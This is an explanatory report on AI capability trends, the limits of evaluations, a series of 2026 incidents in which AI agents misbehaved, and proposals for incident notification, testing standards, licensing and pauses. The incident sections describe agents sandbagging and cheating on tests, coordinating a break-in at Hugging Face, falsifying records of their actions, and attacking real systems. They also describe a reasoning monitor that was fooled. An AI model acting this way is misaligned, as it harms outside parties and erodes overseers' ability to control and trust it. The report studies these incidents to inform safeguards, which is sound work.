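Trends have predicted progress better where researchers could measure it on a scale that starts well above zero and has no obvious ceiling. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used such a scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), ranking software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that models could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models in late 2025 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes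 with an 80 per cent success rate, or just over two hours with a 50 per cent rate. If the trend held, the report said, models would complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

Progress has since been faster than that trend. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 14.5-hour tasks half the time, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

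Small errors in estimating such a trend also grow quickly. If task length starts at 30 minutes and doubles every seven months, it reaches 64 hours after about four years. If it doubles every four months, closer to METR's estimate of the pace since 2024, it exceeds 2,400 hours in the same period, which is over a year of full-time work. A government that planned for one of these outcomes would be badly unprepared for the other.

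Forecasters are also divided over whether AI will speed up its own development. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The Olympiad result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the lower figure, though AI experts had also given that result less than a 10 per cent chance.

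### What capability evaluations miss

Developers can test a model once it exists, but a failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task ten times out of ten. Its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). After 100 straight failures, the figure is 3 per cent, which may be enough for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator used the prompts most likely to produce success. Results depend heavily on the examples and prompts that evaluators choose, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it difficult to show with high confidence that a model can't do something.

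A model can also become more capable after its developer has tested it. Users may connect it to new tools, write software that lets it plan and check its work, or give it more computing time for each answer. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such additions in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). Most improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a 20-fold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. An evaluation done before release therefore covers the model only with the tools available at the time, and nobody can require a new evaluation of an open-weight model each time the tools improve.

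Tests can overstate ability too. Some models have been trained on the questions, and in multiple-choice tests they can find the right answer by a shortcut. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between test results and practical performance the "evaluation gap". It cites a coding agent whose programs worked but needed substantial repair before anyone could use them. It also cites a trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19 per cent, although they believed it had made them faster. Results in one country may not hold in another. In one study, models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. Safeguards can also fail in languages that are rare in the training data, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in another language.

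Test scores are hard to use for security because they can either overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may do worse than its score suggests when it writes business software, and better when a skilled attacker has spent a month adapting it. A government therefore can't correct for the error by adjusting every score by the same amount.

Newer models can often detect when they are being tested, which further complicates evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 suspected a test and considered doing badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. These artificial situations do not show that any model has hidden a dangerous ability from its developer, but evaluators now have to consider whether a model with a low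 score could have done better.

Models also cheat in tests. In one hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its detection method may miss cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so oversight after release cannot easily replace testing.

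Outsiders face all these difficulties with less information than the developers. Leading companies have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell, and they disclose little about how they trained them. Independent scientists cannot afford to repeat the companies' training runs. Governments must therefore either act on limited evidence and risk adopting useless or harmful rules, or wait for better evidence while the danger grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

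### The agent incidents of 2026

Even perfect knowledge of an agent's abilities would not reveal how it will use them. In training, developers reward agents using automated checks that capture only part of what the developers want. Training strengthens any behaviour that passes these checks, including tricks that exploit them. An agent may learn to do the work, to pass the checks by other means, or to do whichever is easier, and these can look the same during training.

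In early July 2026 OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, each supposedly isolated from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted some 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

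The trouble started with the test, whose makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the permitted way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but believed that an automated marker would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have just submitted the answers.

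The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined it anyway. METR attributes this to their belief that the research into cheating would be useful and their general inclination to help other agents. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. At least a fifth showed an interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent did so in small trials. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated marker rather than people.

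About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its anti-hacking filters for the test. Copies of one model are likely to respond to the same message in similar ways, which may be why so few agents held back. A human team of 533 would probably have included more people who refused or raised the alarm.

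METR's account has important gaps. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events up to 13 July, although it says its agents compromised some of the company's own systems after that date. The inquiry also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse. The investigators had far too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors but not lying, and were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

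OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three break-ins by Claude models and later a fourth. In every case, Claude was taking a contractor's hacking test and had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

| Model | What happened | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet studied in depth; no worse than the others on first assessment |
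| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept calling the internet a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Misread the evidence at first, then stopped when it realised the systems were real |

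When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, it considered the break-ins closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. After a longer study, Anthropic withdrew that judgment. It now attributes the break-ins to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence to justify continuing. When investigators made it clearer that the network was real, Mythos 5 continued its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

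Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious, probably because the behaviour was common only in rare circumstances. The first three cases involved six of the roughly 141,000 test runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including one. But when Anthropic simulated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic's earlier testing had never included an exercise that combined signs of reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

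Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the agents took "sustained action against real people" beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

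OpenAI has published the longest list of incidents. In September it disclosed six, the first under a new disclosure policy, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It disclosed four more in October, bringing the total to 19, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but had taken months to discover or disclose them. A long list may reflect careful searching as much as badly behaved agents, so the number of published cases is a poor way to compare developers.

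In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### Dangerous aims, excessive persistence or poor containment

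Observers disagree about what these incidents reveal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written before them, names three conditions for a loss of control: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The report judged that systems at the time were not capable enough. The summer's incidents fell well short of the report's definition of loss of control because people regained control, but agents did evade oversight outside the laboratory.

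The most alarming interpretation is that AI systems are starting to pursue aims their makers did not choose and to hide this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September that the dangers were "real and imminent". Stanciuc reports that he pointed out that agents had escaped containment, attacked in a coordinated way and changed their answers to conceal cheating. The agents at OpenAI knew the attack was outside their task, which supports this interpretation. OpenAI's September list also included an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". That sounds like a bid for independence, though an agent might delete such a rule because it got in the way of a task.

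The investigations give this reading limited support. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has since agreed to give METR broad access to examine the same incidents.

The persistence explanation fits more of the facts. Agents that developers have trained to keep trying will look for another route when the permitted one is closed, and OpenAI called the main model in the July attack a "highly-persistent internal model". But persistence in their own tasks cannot explain why some agents sacrificed those tasks to help others. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If that is the cause, persistence and collaboration, which are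 both useful in ordinary work, combined to produce a mass break-in. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that will do anything to finish a task can cause as much damage as one with hostile aims, and its developer has less reason to suspect it beforehand.

Many security specialists think the main failure was human. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, said the Hugging Face break-in was more about containment than about the attacker. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the contractor's tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But isolation cannot solve the whole problem, because AISI's agents were given internet access on purpose, as are most agents that do useful work for customers.

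Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities, and that people cannot contain what they cannot detect. One of Anthropic's findings supports this. An automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

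Future incidents should help separate these explanations. If poor containment was the main cause, incidents should nearly stop now that developers are isolating their tests. If the cause was persistence, they should become rarer as developers remove impossible tasks and train models to give up, which would fit the fall from 80 to 30 per cent in Anthropic's simulation. The clearest sign of dangerous aims would be an agent doing harm that its assigned task gave it no reason to do. The agents that gave up their own tasks in July come closest to that. Explaining their behaviour would require the kind of inquiry METR has called for, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take months, according to The Decoder.

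## How unforeseen capabilities and accidents could cause a crisis, and what is proposed

The agent break-ins of 2026 mostly harmed companies, and the one national government known to have been upset by them was an American ally. Similar surprises could be far more dangerous between hostile states. A government might misjudge how strong AI has made a rival and refuse a compromise that both sides would have preferred to war. An agent might also accidentally break into another country's network, and that country might mistake the break-in for an attack.

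### Rivals that misjudge each other's strength

During the Cold War, each superpower could photograph the other's missile silos from orbit and count them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A satellite can show the size of a data centre, but not which model runs there or how good it is at finding flaws in a radar system. The strongest models are also often unreleased. Anyone who judged American hacking ability in July by OpenAI's public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have thought AISI's hardest test network was safe. By December, AISI had reported that two newer OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run.

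Fearon's bargaining model shows how this could lead to war. Suppose A has tested a secret AI model and believes it would win with probability 0.75. B knows only A's public models and estimates A's chance at 0.45. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A would then demand a share of at least 0.65 and B would concede at most 0.55, so they could not agree.

If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning, and *c* is the cost of war to each, a deal exists only if:

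*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> ≤ 2*c*

Here the estimates differ by 0.3, while the combined losses from war are 0.2. If each side's losses were 0.2 instead, A would accept 0.55 and B would concede up to 0.65, so they could settle. Misjudged strength is therefore more likely to start a clash that both sides expect to keep small, such as one over a disputed reef, than an all-out war between nuclear powers.

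Uncertainty is dangerous in this model only when it makes the two sides overconfident. If A put its chance of winning at 0.45 and B feared that A's chance was 0.75, both would accept any share for A between 0.35 and 0.85. A government that worries about what a rival is hiding may well become more cautious.

Secret cyberattacks are one likely source of overconfidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Both states would be confident, the attacker because it had hidden access and the victim because it didn't know about the breach. The attacker could not easily correct the victim's mistake, because the victim would close the hole once it found out. A secret AI model creates a similar problem, since any demonstration that convinced a rival would also help the rival prepare.

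AI might also reduce such mistakes. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced systems could be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort judgment. But they expect leaders who must decide quickly from huge streams of AI-generated data to be at particular risk of miscalculating. No known crisis has started this way, so the case rests on Fearon's logic and on how often people have misjudged AI systems so far.

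### An accident that looks like an attack

The OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 did so during an internal training and evaluation exercise. It entered non-public parts of a statistics service, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian government learned of the breach three months later.

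A similar agent might enter a Chinese ministry's network during a confrontation over Taiwan. Investigators in Beijing would find a patient, methodical intrusion and trace it to an American data centre. If the American developer took three months to report the accident, the investigators would have no reason in the meantime to think the intrusion was accidental. American officials might not know about the accident either, and would appear to be lying when they denied involvement.

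Governments have suspected the wrong culprit before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks, and some officials suspected Iraq. The investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, led to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been helping them.

A state caught spying could also blame a runaway agent, so the victim has reason to doubt that excuse. A prompt warning makes it more believable. Suppose the victim thinks that 20 per cent of such intrusions are accidents. Developers report their accidents before the victim notices 70 per cent of the time, while spies, who want to stay hidden, send a false accident report only 2 per cent of the time. The probability that the intrusion was an accident is then:

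- if the report comes first: (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 90%
- if the victim finds the intruder first: (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 7%

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how damaging a delay can be. Spies could also undermine the system. If they sent false accident reports 20 per cent of the time, an early report would raise the estimated probability of an accident to only 47 per cent.

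An accidental intrusion would probably not start a war by itself. States constantly break into one another's networks and rarely respond with force, and the most sensitive military systems are usually not connected to the internet. The danger is greatest when a crisis is already under way and the agent enters a system where an intrusion looks like preparation for an attack. Running more agents also makes accidental intrusions more likely. The first three incidents Anthropic found involved six of about 141,000 test runs. At that rate, a million runs would include about 43 with a break-in, although better isolation should reduce the number.

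### Common standards for testing

At the UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, Xinhua reported. Anthropic's Amodei called for evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier AI capabilities. The United States and China have taken a small step in this direction. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said their new AI dialogue would let them exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The dialogue does not commit either side to slow AI development.

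Common tests could help even if rivals still disagreed about their relative strength. If results moved A's estimate from 0.75 to 0.65 and B's from 0.45 to 0.5, A would demand at least 0.55 and B would concede up to 0.6, so a deal would be possible. Common tests would also help with disagreements that do not come from secrets, since both governments would at least be using the same scale.

Tests can miss abilities, however, and a state can withhold its best model from testing. Results can also reveal secrets. If a government publishes how well its model breaks into a certain type of industrial controller, its rivals learn which controllers to replace. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder progress.

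Governments can share testing methods more safely than test scores. They risk particularly little by sharing tests for loss of control, because each government benefits if the others contain their AI agents. This makes it much easier to cooperate on preventing accidents than on correcting misjudgments of each other's strength. To correct a rival's estimate, a government would have to reveal the ability it most wants to hide, so common standards will probably do little to prevent wars that arise from secret models.

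### A duty to notify

Nuclear powers have faced a similar problem with accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. When the Chernobyl disaster happened in April 1986, Soviet officials announced it only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states negotiated a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours.

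AI has no comparable convention. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Xinhua reports that Altman called for systems to report and classify incidents rapidly, and for secure channels to share newly found threats. It also reports that Amodei called for notification of incidents "significant to global security".

The definition would determine whether a case like the Medicare breach counts. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. This distinction helps with consumer safety but is less useful in a crisis, when a government has to react before it knows how much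 damage an intruder has done. For security purposes, any unauthorised entry into another state's systems should probably count as an incident, even if the agent took nothing.

Domestic laws cover only part of the problem. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require developers to notify a foreign government if an AI agent enters its network, and the 15-day deadline could be too slow in a military confrontation.

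Companies and governments worry that reports will reveal secrets, but most of what a victim urgently needs to know is harmless to share, such as which network the agent entered, when it did so, whether it is still active and whom to call. Delangue, of Hugging Face, went much further and proposed making companies share full agent traces, the complete records of what their agents did. These would help outsiders learn from an accident, but they could also expose unrepaired flaws. Developers could reduce that risk by sending the traces to the victim first and publishing them after repairs.

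### Hotlines and other confidence-building measures

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The American announcement uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese one uses the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

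Bessent described the AI channel as a direct way for either government to quickly alert the other to a serious incident. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as serious or what should happen after an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

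A hotline also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a message that arrives may not reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about the launch of a research rocket, but the notice did not reach Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible missile. The alarm reached President Yeltsin.

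In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a wider set of confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce mistrust and prevent accidental conflict, usually without giving up weapons. Their proposals include talks between armed forces and shared standards for testing military AI. They also suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous ships and aircraft, based on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies. Finally, they proposed keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, a principle Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024.

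The measures may be worth adopting even though critics could object that such promises are easy to break and that a government may use talks to gather intelligence. They require few resources, and even a government that expects to compete fiercely can benefit from an explanation that stops an accidental clash from escalating.

Horowitz and Scharre were mainly concerned with military systems, whose owners would normally know when one had malfunctioned. In 2026 the runaway agents belonged mostly to civilian companies, which sometimes took months to discover or disclose what had happened. A government can't warn a rival about an accident it hasn't heard of, so the new channel will need domestic rules requiring developers to monitor their agents and quickly report serious incidents to their own governments.

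### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Notification can limit the consequences of an accident but cannot prevent one. Developers and governments can also agree in advance on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. A company that decides early is less likely to relax its standards once it has a valuable product and a competitor close behind.

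Thresholds depend on tests that can miss abilities, so one answer is to require safeguards well before models reach the dangerous level. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months and a company tests its models every six, ability could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. The company would have to apply safeguards at about a third of the dangerous level just to cover the interval, and earlier still to allow for errors in the test. However, this would put burdensome restrictions on some harmless models.

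Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks decisions about which models to block will probably be disputed because the science of risk assessment is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can apply a cap without first proving that a particular model is dangerous. The disadvantage is that careful and reckless companies would face the same limit.

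### Licensing and the charge of regulatory capture

Under a licensing system, developers need a regulator's permission to train or release a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed version based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. It would apply to models whose training compute exceeds a large threshold:

1. Before training, the developer gives the regulator its timetable, security measures and estimates of what the model will be able to do. Training starts only if the regulator agrees.
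2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may deploy it and which precautions must continue.

The history of medicine shows why the choice of safety tests matters. In 1937 an American company checked a liquid antibiotic for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The drug contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave regulators only 60 days to reject one. In 1962 it extended the period to 180 days.

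AI regulators would find it harder to choose the right tests. *Certified Safe* names five main problems: preventing secret use of an unapproved model, including inside the company; writing a complete list of requirements; designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them; choosing a compute threshold that excludes harmless models; and limiting the burden on innovation. The accidents of 2026 show how serious the first problem is, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rule requiring a licence only for sale would not have covered it.

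Amodei (2026) outlined a law with some of these features in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block both releases and internal use, through a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

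David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its strongest companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The concern makes economic sense. If approval costs $20 million per model, it adds 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model but 40 per cent to that of a $50 million model. Established companies can also afford more lawyers and may know the regulators personally.

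Several features of the proposal count against the charge. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says he wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm by complying with it. A company seeking protection from regulation would normally want the opposite. The speed limit would also constrain the leading company most. But testing, audits and resident evaluators could favour large companies, so a fair law would exempt smaller developers until their models approached dangerous capabilities.

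### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The developer has to show that a system is safe, instead of waiting for others to show that it is dangerous. Altman similarly said at the UN that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

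In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish several arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a disaster, that controls such as isolation and monitoring would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy enough to behave well even when it could do harm. The first argument is no longer convincing for models that can break into defended networks. In the summer's hacking tests, developers relied heavily on isolation. A safety case would have required someone to state, with evidence, that an agent could not reach the internet. A simple check might then have shown that the contractor's tests in Anthropic's four incidents were still connected to it.

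People can also use a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because those responsible had assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service was safe anyway. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to make similar assumptions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a review before moving from research to staff use and again before release. How much good this does will depend on whether the reviewers are able and willing to reject a weak argument.

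### Outside assessors inside companies

Bringing in people from outside the company can strengthen such reviews. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

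Resident assessors can see unreleased models, ask staff questions and check whether a company follows its own rules. They could also notice problems that no test was designed to find. Assessors with narrower access can miss relevant events. For example, OpenAI limited METR's inquiry into the July attack to events up to 13 July.

Companies fear that assessors will leak valuable secrets, while outsiders fear that companies will use secrecy to suppress criticism. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, and the company can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication. These compromises are reasonable but voluntary. A law like the one Amodei proposes would make it harder for companies to withdraw access after an unwelcome report.

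Assessors do less to reassure other countries. The Chinese government has little reason to accept an American non-profit's word about an American model, especially if the model's developer can remove passages from the report. Assessors from several countries would be more convincing, but they would increase fears of espionage.

### Pauses and waiting periods

Assessments and safety cases take time, but developers have been releasing new models every few weeks or months. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

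OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. In August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because the second pause had a clear trigger and ended with specific repairs, it is easier to judge than a general promise to slow down.

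In September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with AI's abilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security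 work. It will hold back general releases of new frontier models until it has improved its filters against misuse.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The aim is to slow a feedback loop in which each model, before people have understood it, helps to build a stronger one.

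The AI Futures Project modelled how much these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that pausing training for six weeks would delay them by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because other research continues during the pause, and partly because the pause happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

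| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The middle two columns show Lifland's estimates, and the last shows Gould and Bostock's. Because both sets of estimates used the AI Futures Project's model, their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They point out that Amodei wrote in his September essay of gaining "an extra year or two", much more than either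 waiting period would provide.

A delay can be useful even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks may be enough to fix a known security weakness before a thief can steal a new model, or for evaluators to finish their tests. But it is not enough time to solve a basic scientific problem, such as how to make far more capable systems reliably safe. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate for that reason and argues that developers should stop rather than slow down slightly.

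The other main objection is that a one-sided pause helps rivals. Constantin reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of two to three days, since a delay can erase one company's lead while hardly changing when the industry as a whole reaches a given ability. A pause can also reduce a country's lead. About five months after Anthropic's Mythos 5 appeared, a Chinese open model matched it at hacking. If that gap reflected the overall American lead, a six-week halt by every American developer would use up more than a quarter of it.

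Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to slow China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

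Much of this disagreement is about how long it would take to make much more capable systems safe. If a few extra months are enough, the United States could probably slow down alone and keep its lead. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than any US lead over China. In that case, an American slowdown would work only if China joined.

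## Why so few actors build frontier AI, and who depends on them

Any joint slowdown would mainly concern the United States and China, because hardly anyone else can build frontier AI. Newcomers lack money and experienced researchers, but their biggest obstacle is the supply of specialised chips, which depends on a few companies that nobody could replace within several years.

### From lithography machines to trained models

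A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon with light, and finer circuits let a chip do more work with the same electricity. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct that light onto the silicon. A machine costs roughly $200 million or more. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China.

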